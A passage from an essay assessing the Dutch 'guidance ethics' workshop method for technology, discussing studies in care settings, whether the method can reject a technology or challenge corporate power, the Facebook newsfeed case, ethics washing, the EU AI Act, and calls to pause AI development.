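The approach produces many options in a short time, and some are specific. For the stress app, participants suggested letting users decide how often it asks questions, delete their own data, and reply that they do not want to answer now. Someone in the cooking workshop proposed magnets on the kitchen wall to hold a tablet. However, the totals include similar entries, and the study had no comparison group, so an ordinary project meeting might have produced a list of the same length. The study was also not fully independent of ECP, because ECP's moderators led the workshops and one researcher, Brigitte Boon, had supplied the eating-robot case for the 2019 booklet.

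The options did not always match the values that participants had put first. In the cooking workshop, participants proposed few options for health, although it was a main value. They proposed the most for user convenience, which was not. Something similar happened with autonomy in the robot workshop, although that group was too small to split up and did not work explicitly from its main values. A group can therefore agree that a value is important and then spend its time on problems that are easier to solve.

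Gaps in attendance are a more serious weakness. The stress app is meant for people with intellectual disabilities or autism, yet nobody invited a person with an intellectual disability to the workshop about it. The participants chose autonomy as one of the main values on behalf of the people the app is meant for. One person with an intellectual disability had agreed to come to the robot workshop but withdrew that morning for a valid reason. A participant with a disability did attend the cooking workshop, but wrote down effects and options together with a care worker. Relatives, directors and health insurers were also missing. Asking participants to keep absent people in mind may help, but a care worker's guess about what it is like to have an app monitor your stress is a poor substitute for hearing from someone who uses it.

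Siebelink and colleagues compared their results with two Dutch reports by ethics experts on health apps and care robots. The workshops covered all the experts' themes except information overload and justice. Participants also brought up residents' enjoyment and staff's job satisfaction, which an assessment based on a general theory might miss. The researchers suspect that a method that starts with effects close to the user tends to overlook broader values such as social justice. They recommend using ethical frameworks to fill such gaps, so they see guidance ethics as a complement to expert assessment rather than a replacement.

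### AI trained on patient records

Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, combined a review of 25 publications with two three-hour workshops. The first workshop had 17 participants and the second had 13, with some attending both. The participants discussed a Dutch project that uses patient records to study kidney damage caused by medicines. One of its planned tools would help doctors judge afterwards whether a drug had caused a patient's acute kidney injury.

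The workshops revealed facts about the records that a developer could easily miss. Doctors may knowingly risk kidney damage when an antibiotic could save a patient with sepsis. They may also not write down a side effect that everyone knows about, so a developer who saw only the records could wrongly conclude that it hadn't occurred. One general practitioner said that recording side effects can take up to half an hour, and a patient said that her doctor still preferred pen and paper. Participants also pointed out that a 61% probability that an antibiotic had caused the kidney damage could be decisive for one patient and unimportant for another.

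Maris and colleagues list 16 recommendations and credit ten of them at least partly to the workshops. The only one that came from a workshop alone was to develop AI that helps clinicians learn instead of eroding their skills. The recommendations to audit models for unfairness and to test them on different groups of patients came only from the literature. Participants did talk about unequal access to digital care, but the fact that the workshops didn't produce these two recommendations adds to the worry from the Utrecht case that a group may not ask whether a model makes more mistakes for some people than for others. The researchers also presented their early findings from the literature at the second workshop, so agreement between the two sources is less significant than it looks.

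Patients had more of a voice here than in the disability workshops. The Dutch kidney patients' association supplied two patients and two representatives, and the organisers offered patients an introductory meeting beforehand. But nine participants were specialists in medical informatics or AI, and Maris and colleagues acknowledge that patients were under-represented.

### A heart-risk system and Nussbaum's capabilities

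Krom, van de Pavert and Villalobos-Quesada tried another way of checking what a workshop covers, described in the conference abstract *Combining guidance ethics and the capability approach*. They held two workshops on DECIDE, an AI system being developed to help general practitioners and patients make decisions about heart disease risk. For the second, they took extra care to include people who have difficulty with reading, writing or numbers.

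The researchers then analysed the transcripts using the capability approach of the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum. She argues that we should judge people's lives by what they are really able to do and be, and lists ten basic capabilities, such as bodily health and practical reason. Nobody mentioned the theory during the workshops, but participants touched on seven of the ten capabilities. That suggests a broad discussion, though the count should not be read as a score, since one of the capabilities, living with concern for animals and nature, has little to do with a heart-risk system.

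Participants expected the system to have a mostly negative effect on shared decision-making. One imagined panicking after a call from the doctor about a higher risk of a heart attack or stroke. Krom and colleagues argued that such a fright could also lead someone to do things they had long put off, so developers might not need to prevent every negative effect. This may be true for some patients, but the researchers added this reading after the workshops, and a patient's prediction of how they would react cannot show that fear does more good than harm. Participants' negative views should count as a reason for caution, even if a theory allows a more positive interpretation.

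In a related preprint, *Conformity between values and EU legal requirements*, Villalobos-Quesada, de Graaf and colleagues (2025) compared the values of DECIDE's stakeholders with European requirements for trustworthy AI. They found that the requirements did not cover all the relevant values, which supports asking the people involved as well as consulting a standard list.

### Whether anyone carried out the options

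The care studies end before organisations put the results into practice. Siebelink and colleagues call for research into how designers, care organisations and users put the options into practice, and what prevents them. They add that cost and conflicts between values may force organisations to choose among the options. Maris and colleagues did not study how their recommendations would affect fairness, data quality and trust. Krom and colleagues examined what participants expected from a system that was still in development.

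ECP's session reports can mislead on this point. The ECP (2022) template includes a prewritten favourable ending and a prewritten statement that organisations can often take up several of the options straight away.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Where an organisation keeps a spreadsheet of the options it has carried out, a researcher could compare it a year later with what staff and patients say has changed. To find out whether the workshop caused those changes, the researcher would also need similar projects that had used another method or none. For the disability workshops, a simple first check would be whether users of the stress app can now delete their own data.

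## Whether guidance ethics can refuse a technology or challenge power

If people only ask how to use a technology well, they may never reject it. Verbeek and Tijink answered this objection in the 2019 booklet. They write that people who focus on "how?" can still say no, and that it is better not to use a technology if it turns out to be incompatible with our values. They oppose starting with yes or no, because people then leave possible measures undiscussed and often overlook the interests of some groups.

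They do expect refusals to be rare. They argue that the question is usually how to deal with a technology responsibly, not whether to allow it. They mention schools of ethics that hold that people can halt technological development and that ethics should decide when, but they think that situation seldom occurs.

Refusal seems rarer when people describe the technology more broadly. In one of the booklet's examples, a bank wanted to sell its customers' data in anonymised form, and many people objected. Verbeek and Tijink present this as customers setting conditions for internet banking. But the customers rejected the sale outright, and better anonymisation, which a workshop might well have proposed, would not have satisfied them. Any refusal of one use can be described as a condition on something larger. The claim that people seldom need to ask "whether?" is therefore plausible for internet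 banking or robotics as a whole, but much less plausible for a single application, which is what the workshops discuss.

### Who could say no in a workshop

The workshop has no step at which participants decide whether to go ahead. ECP's *Flyer Begeleidingsethiek* (2020) defines action options as measures that make ethically responsible use possible, so dropping the technology does not fit the definition. A participant can still propose it, and the co-moderator can put the proposal in the report.

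The organisation that wanted the technology then makes the decision. It usually asks for the session and sometimes helps to run it, as the Jeroen Bosch hospital did in December 2020 (ECP, *Verslag Begeleidingsethiek werksessie Jeroen Bosch Ziekenhuis*, 2021). Tijink's slides *Ethische kracht in de praktijk* (2023) describe guidance ethics as working "from below, not from above". The ideas do come from below, but the organisation's management chooses among them afterwards.

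This arrangement makes sense because a management team that asked for a session is more likely to act on it, and a director who hears every nurse in the room oppose a system may well cancel it. Verbeek and Tijink note that organisations often see ethics as a "showstopper", and present their approach as an answer to that complaint. This probably gets them invited more often, but it also means that some organisations will choose the method because they do not expect it to stop anything.

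None of the published accounts of the sessions on the Utrecht system, police profiling, facial recognition, disability care, patient records and heart risk records a decision to abandon the technology. The Roermond group came closest when it wanted to ask outsiders whether sensors were the right answer at all. ECP has held more than 100 sessions, so others may have ended in rejection, and organisations may have quietly dropped projects months later. Organisations may also bring only projects that have already passed earlier checks, so that few need rejecting. Still, one documented rejection would support Verbeek and Tijink's reply better than their assurance that "no" is possible.

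ECP could make refusal easier without changing much else. After the groups present their options, the moderator could ask everyone whether the technology would be acceptable if the organisation carried out all of them, and whether it would be if the organisation carried out only the cheap ones. The report could give the answers of patients and staff separately. If management went ahead against their advice, it could explain why in public.

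Defenders of the approach can reply that a workshop does not need a veto if somebody else has one. Dutch employers, for example, need the consent of the works council or, failing that, permission from a court for a system that monitors staff. This is a good reply where such a body exists, but visitors to a football stadium and drivers on the road to Roermond have no such council.

### The Facebook case

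The objection from power starts with the people who developed the method. The booklet lists 26 members of ECP's working group. Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and the telecom company KPN had one member each, so together they had as many as the universities. No member came from a trade union, a patients' or consumer organisation, or a digital rights group. Verbeek chaired the group while he was rector of the University of Amsterdam.

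The companies' membership alone does not prove that they softened the method. They know how their products work and can change them, which Verbeek and Tijink consider an advantage in a participant. The group's discussion of one of those products is a better test. Edo Haveman of Facebook brought in the newsfeed, the list of posts that users see when they open the site. An algorithm orders the posts, and an important factor is engagement, meaning how much people react to them.

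Verbeek and Tijink credit the newsfeed with letting almost anyone publish, making politicians easier to approach and helping movements such as #MeToo. They also identify the main problem. Giving people what they want makes it more likely that sensational posts rise and intellectual ones sink, which is undesirable when the posts are misleading or polarising. These are the options they list, compared with their effect on the ranking:

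| Aimed at | Options | Effect on engagement-based ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Remove fake accounts; detect fake news and clickbait and rank it lower | Lowers some posts, but engagement remains an important factor |
| Environment | Have outside fact-checkers add warnings; prepare a law on transparency in political advertising | No direct effect |
| Users | Teach media literacy; promote the editorial role of newspapers so that people can judge news themselves; create a place with reliable information on vaccination, food and health | No effect |

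Ranking clickbait lower does change the product, but no option gives engagement less weight, lets users choose another order or requires Facebook to explain the ranking. Three of the seven options rely on users to cope better with a feed that the company controls. The case description also does not mention that Facebook sells advertising and so earns more when people stay longer.

Verbeek and Tijink had a reason to go further, because elsewhere in the booklet they observe that platforms are often close to monopolies, so customers cannot rely on the market to get the product they want. They conclude that government has a role. The EU later took on that role with the Digital Services Act of 2022, which obliges very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. Such a feed can still favour popular posts, but it gives users a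 choice that none of the seven options offered.

This case is weak evidence about workshops in general, because it came up in the working group and not in a full workshop with Facebook users. The method would have allowed a user to propose a chronological feed. But the case does show how easily a group can describe a problem correctly and then list measures that don't address its cause, especially when the company concerned supplies the case.

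### Ethics washing and politics

Ethics washing means using ethical talk or procedures to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, asks why companies can so easily use ethics this way. He blames the focus of ethics on principles, dilemmas and theory. Companies can "shop" for the principles that restrict them least, and they put more effort into writing guidelines than into enforcing them. He cites a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on what software engineers did.

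His main example is a paper by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who compared six sets of AI principles and merged them into one framework. He would instead start from a thorough understanding of a particular political and social situation, an idea he takes partly from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss. He also wants ethicists to be open about their own position, including how others might misuse their work.

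Much of this criticism does not apply to guidance ethics, because its workshops begin with a concrete case, postpone the discussion of values and end with measures that someone can carry out. Van Maanen even gives an argument for working this way. In the 1970s, the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin sat on an American commission on research with human subjects. Its members had very different backgrounds, yet they usually agreed on what to do in specific cases and disagreed only when they turned to general moral reasoning. A patient and a data scientist in a workshop might likewise agree on what to do in a particular case, even if they disagree about general moral reasoning.

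But that commission was a public body, while an interested party often requests a guidance ethics session. Van Maanen also demands more political understanding than the first phase of the workshop provides. The expert does not have to explain who will profit, who chose this solution over others, or what the organisation would do without it, though a moderator could add those questions in ten minutes.

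A related argument is that the ethics of technology manufactures acceptance. People who have spent an afternoon improving a system may feel committed to it, and the organisation can say that it consulted them. The session on facial recognition at the Amsterdam football stadium gives this some support, because the group, almost all police staff, recommended telling fans that the method was an improvement. Defenders can rightly answer that acceptance is no bad thing if the system really has become better, but this makes follow-up essential. If an organisation holds a session and carries out none of the options that would require it to give something up, the session has served as ethics washing, whatever the moderators intended.

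Most critics concerned with power are not writing about guidance ethics in particular. Van Maanen criticises an ethics of principles. The philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh told Hulstaert (2026), in *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, that a few billionaires largely determine what our future looks like. In NPO Radio 1's *'Onevenredig' veel aandacht voor doemscenario's AI?* (September 2026), the analyst Paul Verhagen said the basic problem is a lack of democratic control over technology. Siebelink and colleagues do name guidance ethics, but they make the narrower criticism that it may overlook values such as social justice.

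A workshop gives the nurses and patients who attend some influence that they did not have before, and defenders could say this in reply to Coeckelbergh and Verhagen. But that influence is over how one organisation uses a product, while the billionaires' power lies mostly in deciding which products exist.

### Guidance and the AI Act

Verbeek and Tijink accept regulation, such as the EU's privacy law, as one way to adapt a technology's environment. But they call it fairly slow and imprecise, and they want designers to think about values early on.

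In their later book, Tijink and Verbeek discuss guidance ethics as a basis for policy, using the EU's 2024 AI Act as an example. They distinguish vertical oversight, or control from above by law and regulators, from horizontal oversight by the people and organisations involved with an application. They ask whether their view of technology calls for a different way to organise oversight and give substance to legislation. They want any arrangement to be democratic and to protect core values.

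For applications that the Act permits, the two kinds of oversight work well together. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, for instance, but legislators in Brussels cannot work out what this should mean on a psychiatric ward. One sensible approach is the Utrecht proposal that psychiatrists enter their own analysis before they see the computer's estimate. A regulator can then enforce a requirement that management would otherwise drop when money is short.

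The Act also contains outright bans. Since February 2025 it has prohibited social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, systems that infer the emotions of employees or pupils. A ban on nudification apps, which use AI to turn photographs of people into fake nude images, took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

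Asking how to guide a technology is of little use with an app whose whole purpose is to undress people in photographs without their consent. A group could usefully discuss how a general image generator should refuse such requests. But the seller of a nudification app will not convene a workshop, and the women in the photographs, who would count as "actors", do not know they are involved. Only someone with authority over the seller can help them. The ban does not refute Verbeek and Tijink's theory, because they could accept this as one of the rare cases where a technology is incompatible with our values, but it does show that horizontal oversight depends on the goodwill of whoever controls the technology.

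The same ban supports their complaint that legislation is slow. DeepNude, the first widely known app of this kind, appeared in 2019, seven years before the EU ban applied. Supervision has been slow too. In April 2026, more than a year after the Act's first bans took effect, the Dutch cabinet was still explaining to parliament how it planned to supervise compliance (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie*, 2026). A diagram of the plan, *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur*, shows existing regulators supervising AI in their own fields, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A single regulator is mainly responsible for prohibited AI, with separate arrangements for financial institutions.

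A hospital or ministry therefore has good reason to hold a workshop while it waits for rules or for someone to enforce them. Guidance competes with law only when a company or public body uses its workshops to argue for fewer rules. Verbeek and Tijink do not argue for that, but anyone who did could cite their remarks about slow and imprecise law.

### General-purpose AI models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write letters, summarise patient records and produce code. Verbeek and Tijink think discussions about AI in general become relevant only when they touch on practice. A hospital can make its discussion practical by choosing one use, such as summarising records. Participants could then decide who checks the summaries, when staff should not use them, and what patients should know.

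They could do much less about the technology itself. A few developers decide what data to train a model on, what it should be able to do and when to release it, usually before any particular hospital has thought of using it. The group that works on the technology could choose a supplier, change some settings or limit the model's access to records, but it could not retrain the model. Verbeek and Tijink recognise the general problem when they write that better design often depends on designers and technology companies.

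Their booklet also contains a partial solution in the "ethics factory" (*ethiekfabriek*) they wanted to build, a shared collection of options for action that other organisations and developers could use. If fifty hospitals found the same fault in a model, they could make the same demand of its developer, and a ministry could write that demand into its contracts. This would give local workshops some collective bargaining power, though a large developer might still rather lose the Dutch hospitals as customers than meet the demand.

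Even a very good collection of options would miss risks that are not tied to any one place of use. A model that can help someone break into computer networks is dangerous even if every hospital uses it responsibly, and hospital staff would have no reason to raise it. A developer could hold its own workshop on whether to release a model, with outsiders present. It would then be sponsor, expert and decision-maker at once, and have even more control over the discussion than Facebook had over the newsfeed case. The AI Act addresses these wider risks by placing duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models, under the European Commission's supervision.

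### Calls to pause AI

Some people want to halt the development of more powerful models, at least for a time. In March 2023, more than 1,100 people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several philosophers, signed an open letter within days. According to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not.

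Leading developers have since made similar appeals. Nieuws.nl's *Anthropic wil 'pauzeknop' voor geavanceerde AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and the researcher Marina Favaro argued for a "pause button" to give people time to examine the consequences of the most advanced systems. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urgently called on the sector to pause, saying that this was the only way to keep understanding and controlling AI. NPO Radio 1's *Waarschuwen AI-topmannen terecht voor AI?* (2026) asked a law professor and a philosopher of technology whether he was right.

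Verbeek does not appear to have taken a public position on any of these calls. His closest statement is his 2019 remark, with Tijink, that ethics is seldom in a position to halt development. In their later book, Tijink and Verbeek mention warnings by Stephen Hawking and, in 2023, Yuval Harari that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity. They treat these warnings as examples of a long tradition, going back to the myth of Icarus, that sets humans against technology. They do not assess in the opening chapter whether the danger is real.

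Verbeek's work as rector of the University of Amsterdam fits the idea of guidance. *AI and education at the UvA* (University of Amsterdam, 2023) describes an event on ChatGPT in teaching that he organised with the university's teaching centre to gather questions and ideas and encourage open discussion. Others in Dutch universities wanted a firmer line. An *Open Letter* (2025) to their boards opposed the uncritical adoption of AI and asked them to reconsider financial ties with AI companies, which would be unlikely to come up in a workshop on one chatbot in one course. Verbeek left the university to become president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences on 1 September 2026 (Hemmer, *Farewell rector Peter-Paul Verbeek*).

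A philosopher of technology can oppose a pause without being complacent about power. *AI is why we should NOT set aside human judgement* (Institute of Philosophy, Czech Academy of Sciences, 2023) reports that Coeckelbergh called banning or suspending AI "too crude a measure" in June 2023, three years before he criticized the billionaires. Verbeek's theory does not require him to oppose a pause. Amodei and Clark run a company that builds AI, so they are not judging it from outside. A temporary halt would be a reasonable form of guidance if it gave people time to study a model while they could still change it.

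A workshop could not bring about such a halt. The signatories of 2023 wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key actors. A developer that stopped alone might fall behind the others, so a pause needs an agreement between companies, or between governments that can compel them.
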